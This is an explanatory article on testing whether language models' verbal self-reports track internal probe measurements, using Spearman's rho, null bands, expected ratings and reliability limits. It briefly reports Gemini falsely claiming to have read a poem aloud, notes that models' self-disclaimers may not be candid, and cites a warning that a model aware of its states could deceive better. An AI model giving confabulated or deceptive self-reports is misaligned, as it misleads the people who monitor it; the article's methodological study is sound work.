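# Testing whether language models' verbal self-reports track their internal states: Spearman correlation and null bands

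## What the test asks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may write that they enjoy a conversation, find a task tedious, or have no feelings at all. A verbal report, or self-report, is what a model says about its own state or processing, as a number, a label or free text. Researchers with access to the model can also measure what happens inside it while it writes, and check whether its reports vary with those measurements. They commonly do this by calculating a rank correlation and comparing it with the range of values that chance would produce.

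Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, give a typical case. They had a small open model, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, hold 40 conversations of ten turns each on everyday subjects such as meal planning and sleep hygiene, with a second model playing the user. After each turn they added a message asking, "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The model never saw its earlier ratings. Separately, they computed a happiness score from the model's inner workings during the reply it had just given, before the question arrived. The timing matters because they found in a later version of the paper that asking shifts the state. A rating of 7 or a score of 0.9 means little by itself, so they tested whether ratings and scores rise and fall together over 400 such pairs, using Spearman's rho, the rank correlation explained below.

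### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes by predicting the next token, appending it to the text and starting again. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers a few thousand long in a small model, and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running sum for each token is called its residual stream. Some of the updates come from attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens, transform it and add it to the current token's stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. If the model answers "7", that is because the final vector made "7" a likely next token.

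Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes, and in this field the word usually means the residual stream at a chosen layer. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are weighted mixtures of the entries, so no single entry has to represent happiness. To find a direction for happiness, researchers record activations while the model writes happy replies and while it writes sad ones, then fit a direction that separates the two sets. The simplest method subtracts the sad average from the happy one. A linear probe then measures how far a new activation vector points along that direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For a direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activations (2, 1, 5), the probe score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. The 5 is the largest activation, but it doesn't affect the score because its weight is 0.

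### Two columns, a correlation and a band

The test starts with two numbers for each case, the verbal report and an internal measure, which here is the probe score. The example uses five invented conversations.

| Conversation | Rating | Rank of rating | Probe score | Rank of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 0.9 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
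| E | 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks of two sets of values. It ranges from −1, when the two orders are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. Ranks suit this problem because nobody knows how much the probe score should change when a rating goes from 4 to 5. In the table, the two orders are the same except that A and C are swapped, and rho is 0.9.

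With only five conversations, a rho of 0.9 could be due to chance. Five ratings can be matched with five scores in 120 ways. Five of these give a rho of 0.9 or more and another five give −0.9 or less, so random matching produces a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The 120 values form a null distribution, the values the statistic takes when the link between ratings and scores is deliberately broken. The null band is the central range of this distribution, usually 95%, and 0.9 falls inside it. With 40 independent conversations, the band would shrink to roughly ±0.31, so a much weaker correlation would fall outside it.

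### Why not just ask?

A test is needed because a model can describe its internal states at length and in good prose, but the description would read much the same whether or not anything inside the model corresponded to it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. In the last of the account's six steps, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times and adjusted it until it felt right, although it had no means of reading aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think the whole explanation for this claim is that a human poet might well have written it.

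Models learn from text that is full of people describing their inner lives. Lindsey (2026) describes this text in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* as a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, which a model can follow whether or not it is one. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that in the first and longest phase of training, a model predicts text that others wrote, so "I" almost always refers to someone other than the model. Knowing about Reddit users helps a model continue a Reddit comment that begins "When I try to examine my visual perception, I", but knowing about its own activations would be close to useless. The argument leaves open whether some capacity for introspection arises as a by-product, but it means we can't assume that a model has learned to introspect because it talks like an introspective being.

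Developers then train the model further, and this training can shape how it talks about itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training them towards the values in a document that the company calls Claude's constitution. In automated interviews, Mythos 5.1 was mildly positive about its circumstances, and its ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent across interviews. However, one would also expect a well-learned answer to be consistent. Mythos 5.1 often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's welfare findings, reports that the sister model Claude Opus 5 did so 74% of the time and called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time. These disclaimers are not necessarily candid, because they are also verbal reports that came out of the same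 training.

A model that gives the same rating every time cannot pass the correlation test. If it always answers 7, its ratings have no rank order to compare with the probe's readings, so Spearman's rho is undefined. For rho to exceed the null band, the ratings have to rise and fall with those readings.

### The human precedent

People can also be unreliable when they report the causes of their own behaviour. The standard reference is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to name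 Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to the test on language models. Subjects read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, among them her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Afterwards they said how much each fact had swayed their judgement. For judgements of her intelligence, their reports correlated .94 with the true effects, which would be very high by the standard of most work on language models. But observers who had never seen the file, and who only guessed how such facts would sway a person, scored .98. Both correlations apparently run over just the five facts, and the paper gives no null distribution for them. For how much the subjects liked her, their reports correlated −.31 with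 the true effects, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an outsider who knows the general situation. Information that a person or model has about itself, and that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks, is now called privileged access.

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review applies less to a happiness rating than people who cite it tend to suppose. They granted that people know their own emotions and sensations better than observers do, but thought the processes behind them were hidden. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, uses the same distinction to criticise the stockings study, arguing that it tested knowledge of what caused a decision and not introspection of the deciding itself. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*,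 called the 1977 review selective and objected that similarity between subjects' and observers' reports is a confounded test of access. But the review also covers studies of states rather than causes, and in the two that reported a correlation between people's stated motivation and their behaviour, it was nil. The human evidence therefore does not justify trusting reports of states without checking them. The comparison with an outside observer is the part of the human studies most worth keeping, and a correlation between ratings and probe scores does not include it.

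### What would count as introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions on a model's description of its own state. The first is that the description be accurate. The second, grounding, requires that it depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned the phrase in training and could say it without examining its own state. The third, internality, requires that the state's influence not run through text the model has already produced. A model that a user has tricked into misbehaving may notice this from its own strange replies, as any reader of the transcript could. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires that the model register that it is in the state before or while it says so. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model towards the word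 "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is true and the state caused it, but the model did not recognise the state until it had produced the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his own experiments, which insert concepts into a model's activations and look for changes in its reports, offer only indirect evidence on this last condition.

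Comșa and Shanahan use a weaker definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is and that the model cannot look up. Gemini Pro 1.0, run at a low setting, guessed that its temperature was relatively low because its recent answers had been consistent and focused. At a high setting, the same prompt did not produce an accurate answer. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct guess as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the guess. The guess fails Lindsey's definition because that influence ran through the model's own output. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that requiring only a causal link is too permissive, because it is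 easy to think of deviant causal routes that would qualify. It also notes that Song and colleagues propose testing instead whether a model has better access to its own states than a third party can have, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's rule.

Of these conditions, a correlation directly tests only accuracy, and only in a relative sense. A model that always rates itself two points too high gets the same rho as one that is exactly right, as long as the scale has room. The correlation does not test the causal conditions. Suppose a user writes that her dog has died. The probe score drops because the direction responds to sad material, and the rating drops because people give low ratings in sad conversations. Over many conversations, the scores and ratings move together and rho falls outside the null band, although the model may have inferred its rating from the user's words or its own condolences,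 without using the state that the probe measures. Shuffling breaks any link between ratings and scores, whatever its cause, so a rho outside the band makes chance matching a poor explanation but does not rule out inference from the text.

To test grounding, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Martorell and Bianchi's definition requires both that the rating rise and fall with the probe score and that pushing the activations along the probe's direction move the rating the expected way. A correlation inside the null band doesn't prove that the model can't report its states. The probe may be poor, or, as Lindsey allows, the model may register a state that never shows in its text.

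### Who wants the answer

Developers who assess the welfare of their models have the most obvious use for this test. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists self-reports and emotion probes together among its methods, and if the two disagree, an assessor needs to know which to believe. The test also matters to people who monitor models for safety. A probe requires access to the model's weights and has to be fitted afresh for each model and concept, whereas anyone can question a chatbot, so trustworthy answers would let people monitor models whose weights are private. Lindsey warns that a model that knows its own states well might also deceive better. Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a model represent, can use the report to check the probe. Martorell and Bianchi point out that a report that follows the probe supports it with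 evidence from outside the material used to fit it. This check is weaker the less independent the report is, and the example of the dog that died is a problem for it too.

The test can't show whether models have experiences. It computes rho from two columns of numbers, and rho would be the same whether or not the system that produced them had experiences. Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether models do, and Lindsey sets the question aside. Comșa and Shanahan presume that no conscious experience accompanied Gemini's guess about its temperature, but they still count the guess as introspection.

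## Turning reports and activations into numbers

Researchers can turn a report or a set of activations into a number in several ways, and the choice can change the ranking of the conversations.

### Printed, sampled and expected ratings

Suppose a model assigns next-token probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the digits 6, 7 and 8 after one conversation, and 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45 after another. Under greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, the model answers 7 both times, although it came closer to answering 8 after the second conversation.

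Under sampling, the model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, so the later conversation gets an 8 more often. But a single draw from each conversation often doesn't show this difference. The later conversation gets the higher rating 36.5% of the time, the two tie 44% of the time, and the earlier one gets the higher rating 19.5% of the time. Averaging over more draws reduces the noise, but slowly. One draw has a standard deviation of about 0.6 here, so it takes about 36 draws per conversation to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.1.

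The expected rating is the average that endless sampling would approach, and a researcher who can see the probabilities can calculate it directly:

expected rating = Σ d · p(d) ÷ Σ p(d), with both sums over the digits d = 0 to 9

Here p(d) is the probability that the answer begins with the digit d. The earlier conversation scores 6 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.2 and the later one scores 7.4, so they no longer tie. A scale from 0 to 9 suits the formula because every answer is one token long, whereas many models split "10" into two tokens.

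The division matters because some probability goes to tokens that are not digits. Suppose the model gives the three digits probabilities of 0.08, 0.48 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.2 goes to "As", the start of "As an AI, I don't have feelings". Dividing by 0.8 gives 7.2 again, although the model would decline to answer one time in five. Even if 99% of the probability were on declining, the formula would still return a rating, based on the remaining 1%. A study that uses expected ratings should therefore also report the total probability on the digits.

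*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), the later version of their paper on happiness ratings, uses expected ratings throughout, a method taken from automated evaluation, where language models grade texts. They needed this method because printed ratings varied too little. In the April 2026 version, printed ratings took only 1.1 to 3.9 distinct values on average, and their entropy was between 0.03 and 1.10 bits. Entropy measures how spread out the values are. It is 0 if the model always gives the same digit and 3.32 bits if it uses all ten equally often. Sampled ratings had an entropy of 0.68 to 2.05 bits, and expected ratings 3.1 to 3.7.

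Part of that last increase comes from the bin width. An entropy of 3.7 bits requires at least 13 categories, so the expected ratings must have been sorted into bins narrower than a whole point, and narrower bins raise the entropy of any continuous quantity. In another analysis in the April version, the entropy of expected happiness ratings is between 0.88 and 1.69 bits. The collapse of the printed ratings does not depend on bins, though, and it leaves almost no differences to rank.

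Expected ratings still clustered around whole numbers in Google's Gemma 3 4B, because the model put most of its probability on one digit. Small differences between expected ratings can also be unrelated to happiness. In a conversation about sleep, for example, repeated mentions of eight hours could make the digit 8 slightly more probable regardless of the model's state.

### Whether an expected rating is still a report

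Someone chatting with the model never sees an expected rating such as 7.2. It is arguably still a verbal report, since it summarises what the model would answer if asked the same question many times, and it uses only the probabilities from which the model draws its words. But a report usually means something a speaker has actually said, and a printed 7 doesn't show that the model also gave some probability to 8. The expected rating can even be a number that the model would never give. If half the probability is on 2 and half on 8, the expected rating is 5.

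Expected ratings seem reasonable to accept as reports as long as the conclusion is about how the model tends to answer. If a correlation appears with expected ratings but vanishes with printed ones, a user who asks once will learn little from the reply. This matters when the people monitoring a model can't see its probabilities.

Using probabilities also makes the report less independent of the internal measure. The model computes the digit probabilities from its residual stream at the token where the answer starts. If the probe score comes from the same token, the report and the score describe the same step of computation, and they may agree because the probe partly detects the digit the model is about to print. Martorell and Bianchi list this as a limitation of their own measurements at that position.

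### Counting words

With free text, the model doesn't have to rate its state on a scale, but researchers still have to turn the text into numbers. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) invited three Claude models to talk about whatever they liked, using three wordings and 100 requests per wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku extracted five keywords from each answer, and the researchers counted how often each keyword came up. When they asked Claude Opus 4 what it would most like to talk about "if you could select anything", the keyword "consciousness" appeared 74 times. When they only told it to feel free to talk about anything, the most common keywords were "liminal" and "spaces", and "consciousness" was not among the top ten.

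The drop in the count overstates the change. In its answers about liminal spaces, Opus 4 wrote about tidal pools, sea life and the passing of time, and often hinted at experience and contemplation without naming them. Tagliabue and Dung therefore recommend a classifier based on meaning rather than keywords.

A reply that is twice as long contains roughly twice as many of most words, so researchers who count words should use rates instead of totals. This applies both to ordinary words and to words a model has invented for its own processing.

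### The same question in other words

The text around a question can shift the answer even when the situation stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four commercial models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. With every action, the model also had to label its state and rate how aversive it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs, the model had access to a tool that did nothing but was described as resetting its "internal processing state to baseline" and recommended for moments of strain. Ratings averaged 1.17 points lower on the action after the model used this tool. Szeider had no internal measure and computed no correlation. He tested the drop with a mixed-effects regression, which allows for differences between runs, and his control was a neutral tool that checked the system's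 status.

The models decided when to use the tools, which makes the 1.17 hard to interpret. After an unusually high rating, the next one tends to be lower whatever happens in between, and the reset tool's description encouraged models to use it when strain was high. Szeider replies that ratings fell 0.87 points less after the neutral tool when he pooled the models. This is only a partial answer, because the neutral tool's description didn't encourage models to use it under strain. A comparison of whole runs is more convincing, because Szeider decided which tool each run offered. Ratings rose over the session in every model, but less in runs with the reset tool. The increase was 0.65 points instead of 1.60 in Claude Opus 4.5, although the difference was slight in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

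The description seems to account for most of the drop. When Szeider kept it but had the tool return a neutral message, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. He also told the models to treat such language as cosmetic and to rate only their progress on the task. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell after a reset, Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to draw a conclusion.

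Szeider sees two possible explanations. The models may have written what suited the description without any internal change. Or the description may have changed their state, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and they reported the change accurately. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but an internal measure could help. If a probe score fell together with the ratings, the placebo explanation would be more plausible, provided the probe wasn't just responding to the soothing words in the description.

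The labels that the models wrote beside their ratings changed much less. Szeider sorted them into positive, negative and neutral. The positive share rose from 34.5% to 39.4% after a reset, but the change was not statistically significant (chi-squared test, p = 0.46). More than half of the labels were neutral before and after the reset. Sorting misses any change within a category, so the result doesn't show that the models' words were steadier than their ratings.

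Tagliabue and Dung tested the effect of wording with a longer questionnaire, adapted from the psychologist Carol Ryff's wellbeing scale, which covers topics such as autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life. They gave models versions of it that differed in form but not in meaning, and the answers generally changed from one version to another. Some narrower patterns persisted, so the changes were not purely random, but the result is evidence against treating any one version's scores as a measure of the model's wellbeing.

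A change of wording that raises every rating by the same amount doesn't change a correlation, but neither study gives much reason to expect a uniform shift. The drop Szeider found ranged from 0.38 points in GPT-5.1 to 1.52 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratings can also be too insensitive to wording. When Martorell and Bianchi changed the question to ask how happy the user seemed, the new ratings rose and fell with the model's ratings of itself almost as closely as ratings of "the assistant" did.

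### Building a probe

On the activation side, the usual measure is a probe score. The recipe in *Don't Ask* is a version of the difference-of-means method, and for happiness it goes as follows:

1. Write two opposed system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one telling the model to be happy and the other telling it to be sad. Have it answer the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under each.
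2. At every layer, average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, which gives one vector per answer.
3. Average the happy vectors and the sad vectors separately, and subtract the sad average from the happy one.
4. Divide each entry of the result by its variance within the two sets, then rescale the whole vector to length 1.
5. Compute probe scores for 40 held-out texts that express happiness or sadness, and keep the layer at which the scores separate them best.

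Because the questions are the same under both prompts, the subtraction largely cancels what the answers have in common, such as their topics. Dividing by the variance gives less weight to entries that vary a lot between answers of the same kind. For example, if a vector has two entries, and happy and sad answers differ by 3 on the first and by 1 on the second, the direction without the division is (0.95, 0.32). If the variances are 9 and 1, the division turns (3, 1) into (0.33, 1), which rescales to (0.32, 0.95). The second entry now has more weight because it varies less between answers of the same kind.

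The last step measures separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If happy texts score 1.2 on average and sad texts 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, then d is 3 and the groups hardly overlap. Across eight models and four states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity), the chosen layers had values from 1.54 to 6.29, so some probes separated the texts much better than others. These values are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many layers on the same 40 texts. But Martorell and Bianchi chose the layers without looking at any ratings, so the choice did not favour a high correlation.

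The April version also excluded the first and last fifth of the layers, and used held-out texts that came from neither the model under test nor the training questions. Without such texts, a probe could score well by detecting the model's habits in answering those particular questions.

Some internal measures, such as the norm of an activation vector, need no training. The norm is the vector's length, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (2, 1, 5) has a norm of √30, or about 5.5. Researchers can compute the norm for any model, but it has no built-in connection with happiness or any other concept, and it varies with the layer and the token. Its scale also differs greatly between models. When Martorell and Bianchi added probe directions to activations, Meta's LLaMA 8B needed multipliers between 2 and 16 and Gemma 27B between 500 and 3,000, because the two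 models' residual streams differ so much in size. Raw probe scores have the same problem, so researchers need to standardise them within each model before comparing models.

Output entropy, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, is a more natural match for reports of uncertainty. For the digit probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, it is about 1.30 bits. Measuring it at the token that also supplies the expected rating makes the two mathematically dependent. An expected rating of exactly 9, the top of the scale, requires all the digit probability to be on 9, which makes the entropy over the digits 0. Ratings near either end of the scale therefore necessarily have low entropy. A researcher can avoid this by measuring entropy over the model's previous reply instead.

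### Checking a probe without the report

Before researchers use a probe to judge self-reports, they need evidence, independent of those reports, that it measures what its name suggests. In the April version, Martorell and Bianchi steered the models by pushing their activations along the probe's direction, then checked whether the self-reported rating moved the expected way. It moved the wrong way for focus in the 1B LLaMA model and for impulsivity in the 8B one, so they left both out when averaging the agreement between ratings and probe scores at each model size. Both had shown almost no agreement. By their figures, including impulsivity would have lowered the 8B average from 0.61 to 0.46 in isotonic R², the share of variation that a steadily rising or falling curve explains. The excluded probes may have been bad, as they suggest, but removing probes because they disagree with the self-reports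 also raises the average agreement among those that remain.

*Don't Ask* replaces this check with two that do not involve ratings. In one, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 user messages twice, steering it towards happiness for one answer and towards sadness for the other. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then picked the answer that sounded happier. They did the same for the other three states, at three strengths of steering. Overall, the judge picked the intended answer between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and state, with a median of 82%, and binomial tests put every model-state pair above the 50% expected by chance. The results at each strength are rough because each rests on only 20 comparisons. Even when neither answer was steered, the judge's hits ranged from 6 to 14 out of 20, as random guessing would produce.

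Steering shows that a direction affects what the model writes, but the probe may still not give sensible readings in a long conversation. For the other check, the researchers picked 100 turns from existing conversations and had the model write new replies with an added instruction, such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible." They deleted the instruction before computing the score because the word "happiest" might have raised it. Replies written under the happy, interested, focused or impulsive instruction scored higher than those written under the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and 31 of the differences were significant in a bootstrap over conversations. The exception was the interest score for Alibaba's Qwen 7B, where the difference was only 0.21 standard deviations. The typical difference was between 2.0 and 6.7 standard deviations, depending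 on the state.

A probe can pass both checks and still overlap with the other probes. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and the cosines between the four probes ranged from −0.45 to 0.54. So a happiness score may partly measure interest or focus. A researcher who fits several probes can report the cosines between them.

### Whose emotion the probe measures

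The checks show that the direction is associated with happy-sounding text, but not that the text reflects a state of the model. The judge saw only the words. In the instructed replies, the model wrote happily because it was told to, and the replies used to fit the probe were also performed on instruction. The choice of layer makes this worse because it favours directions that separate happy from sad texts that the model did not write. A probe built this way could do well by measuring the emotion expressed in whatever text the model is processing.

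Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues in which emotion probes followed the emotions of any character in a text, not only those of the model. Suppose a user working on a novel asks for a letter from a grieving widow and is delighted with the result. A happiness probe's score will probably be low while the model writes the letter. If the model then rates its own happiness at 8, the rating and the score will disagree, but the rating may still be right, because the low score may reflect the widow's grief.

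Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure something closer to expressed emotion. They argue that this does not affect their main conclusion, because a self-report that fails to follow even the emotion in the model's last reply is a poor measure of its state. This argument holds for weak correlations, which are mostly what the later version found, but not for the strong correlations that the April version reported for some states. A model could produce those by rating the tone of its own text. To distinguish rating tone from reporting an internal state, a study needs conversations in which the text's tone differs from the model's supposed state, such as a friendly and successful collaboration on a tragedy.

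### What to fix in advance

These choices let a researcher search for a good result, often unintentionally. A model with 28 layers, measured at two token positions and questioned in four wordings, yields 224 correlations. Even if ratings and scores were unrelated, about 11 of these would fall outside a 95% null band on average. The researcher should therefore settle the choices before computing any correlation between ratings and scores.

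Researchers can choose the layer using held-out texts, as in the recipe above, but they have to choose the token position based on the question under study, because different positions give different measurements. In *Don't Ask*, the score at the token where a reply starts and the average score over the same reply had median correlations of only 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the state, after adjusting for the turn of the conversation. For interest, one of the states measured, two of the eight models showed a negative correlation. Martorell and Bianchi tested these correlations with a bootstrap over conversation topics, not with a null band. Whether the position comes before or after the rating question also matters, because asking the question shifts the state.

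One of the probes contrasts impulsive with planning replies, and its score could rise towards either end, depending on the sign. The rating question asks about impulsivity, so the score has to rise with impulsivity too. The researcher should set the sign from the texts used to build the probe, before computing the correlation, and then count a negative correlation as a failure. If the sign is left open, the researcher can present a correlation of −0.4 as a success by claiming that the probe is reversed.

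Fixing the wording means fixing the exact question, the scale and all the prompt text before the question. It also means deciding how to handle refusals and whether to use printed, sampled or expected ratings. Since rewording the question can change the answers, it is worth writing several versions in advance and publishing the correlation for each, including those inside the null band.

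## Spearman's rank correlation and what lowers it

Spearman's rho measures how consistently a model's self-ratings rise with the probe scores of its internal state. It is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. The Pearson correlation, r, is the covariance of two variables (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line, whereas rho reaches 1 whenever a higher probe score always comes with a higher rating, even if the relation is curved.

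Ranks suit ratings, which have no fixed unit, because stretching either scale without reordering the values doesn't change the ranks. But ranks don't reflect how far apart the values are, so two expected ratings that differ by only 0.001 still get different ranks, even if the difference has nothing to do with happiness.

### A worked example

Take eight conversations in order of their probe scores, with the ranks of the model's ratings underneath.

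| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of probe score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank of report | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranks in each row average 4.5, and the squared deviations from that average add up to 42. Multiplying each conversation's two deviations together and adding the products gives 35, so rho is 35 ÷ 42 = 0.83. A well-known shortcut gives the same answer from the squared differences, which add up to 14:

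rho = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 14) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.83

Here d is the difference between a conversation's two ranks and n is the number of conversations.

The example also shows how ranks limit the effect of an extreme value. If the raw values were the same as the ranks, Pearson's r would also be 0.83. Raising the highest probe score from 8 to 80 would then lower r to 0.47 but leave rho unchanged.

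### Ties

Language models often repeat the same rating, and by convention each tied value gets the average of the positions the tied values occupy. Suppose the model answers 7 in the six conversations with the lowest probe scores and 8 in the other two. The six 7s occupy positions 1 to 6 and each gets rank 3.5, while the two 8s each get 7.5. The model has made no ordering mistake, since every conversation rated 8 has a higher probe score than every conversation rated 7. But the squared deviations of the report ranks add up to 24, instead of the 42 they would without ties, and the products of the report and probe rank deviations also add up to 24. Rho is therefore 24 ÷ √(42 × 24), or 0.76.

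The shortcut formula wrongly gives 0.79 here because it assumes that each row contains every rank from 1 to 8 exactly once, which is false when values are tied. With ties, Spearman's correlation should be computed as the Pearson correlation of the averaged ranks.

Ties lower the maximum rho more when the ratings are unevenly divided. In a large sample with only two ratings, where a share p of the cases gets the higher one, perfect ordering gives a rho of √(3p(1 − p)). That is 0.87 if the two ratings are equally common, 0.52 if one case in ten gets the higher rating, and 0.38 if one in twenty does. With three equally common ratings, the maximum is 0.94. Having few levels therefore lowers the maximum only slightly unless one rating dominates, as it often does when a model prints its answer. If a model nearly always answers 7, a rho of 0.5 can mean perfect ordering, while the same rho would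 mean quite poor ordering in a model that uses the whole scale.

One remedy is to divide the observed correlation by the largest one that the observed values allow, which occurs when both variables are in the same order. *Directional nature of the product–moment correlation coefficient and some consequences* describes this for Pearson's r. The same division for rho would turn 0.76 into 1. This is informative about ordering, but it hides the fact that someone who sees six identical 7s can't tell those six conversations apart. It seems best to report the ordinary rho next to its maximum.

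### Shape and range

Rho can also be low when a strong relation changes direction. If the ratings for eight conversations, in order of probe score, are 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 4, rho is exactly 0, even though the score completely determines the rating. This could happen if a model reported the most focus on moderately difficult tasks while the probe score tracked difficulty. A scatter plot would show this pattern.

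A narrow range of cases lowers the correlation even if the model reports just as well. Suppose that over a wide mix of conversations, the probe scores account for 49 of every 100 units of variance in the ratings, which makes r 0.7. If the researcher repeats the study with only conversations about cooking, where the scores have half the standard deviation, their contribution falls to a quarter of its former size, or 12.25 units. The other 51 units remain, so the new r is √(12.25 ÷ 63.25), or 0.44. Karl Pearson noticed this effect, as *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* recounts, and he and Charles Spearman were the first to propose corrections for it.

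The choice of conversations therefore matters as much as the choice of probe. In their later version, Martorell and Bianchi mixed everyday topics with situations meant to bring out particular states, to get a wider range. The ratings still correlated only weakly with the scores from before the question, so a narrow choice of topics is a less likely explanation for the weak correlation.

The ends of a rating scale also narrow the range. A model that would have distinguished four very happy conversations has to give them all a 9 if the scale stops there. In the eight-conversation example, tying the top four in an otherwise perfect order lowers rho only to 0.94. Floors and ceilings lower rho more when they squeeze the ratings together without tying them, because a little noise can then reorder many cases.

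### Other measures of association

Some studies report isotonic R² alongside rho. It is the share of the variance in ratings that the best-fitting curve that never decreases can explain. Martorell and Bianchi used both measures in their April version because a model's ratings may follow the right order on average but vary widely at any given score. Rho was 0.76 and isotonic R² was 0.54 for interest, compared with 0.40 and 0.12 for focus.

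Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of cases that both variables put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the worked example, 23 of the 28 pairs agree and 5 disagree, so tau is (23 − 5) ÷ 28 = 0.64. Tau is easier to interpret than rho but usually smaller, so a tau from one study isn't directly comparable with a rho from another. A version called tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties.

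| Example | Rho | Tau-b | Isotonic R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conversations without ties | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Perfect order, six 7s and two 8s | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ratings that rise and then fall | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

Isotonic R² equals 1 for the tied ratings because a curve with one step fits them exactly. But it is almost always above zero, because the curve also fits increases that occur by chance. If the ratings of eight conversations are in random order, isotonic R² still averages about 0.25. With 40 independent conversations, the average is 0.08. When Martorell and Bianchi replaced their probes with random directions, isotonic R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, so a value of 0.12 is hard to interpret without knowing what values chance would produce.

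Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, can detect relations of any shape. In the example where the relation rises and falls, it is 2 bits, the whole entropy of the ratings. But a naive calculation would also give 2 bits after shuffling the ratings, because each probe score occurs only once and therefore identifies its rating exactly. To avoid this, researchers have to group or smooth the scores, and they need many cases. Mutual information also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a model that reports its happiness correctly from one that reports it backwards.

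### The reliability ceiling

Noisy ratings or probe scores will keep the correlation modest even when a model reports its state faithfully. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is stable signal, and the reliabilities of the ratings and the probe scores together limit the correlation that researchers can expect to observe.

The derivation takes a few lines. Write the rating as X = T + E, where T is the stable part and E is noise, and write the probe score as Y = U + F in the same way. If the noise terms are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they cancel out of the covariance on average, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). They do not cancel out of the variances. Var(X) is Var(T) + Var(E), which equals Var(T) divided by the reliability of X, and the same holds for Y. Since r is the covariance divided by the square root of both variances multiplied together, the result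 is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27. A true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.55. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* uses the same derivation to examine how closely protein levels in yeast follow the levels of the messenger molecules that encode them. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows the effect in data from people. The researchers discarded parts of their measurements to lower the reliability, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the correlations between tasks tended to be too low.

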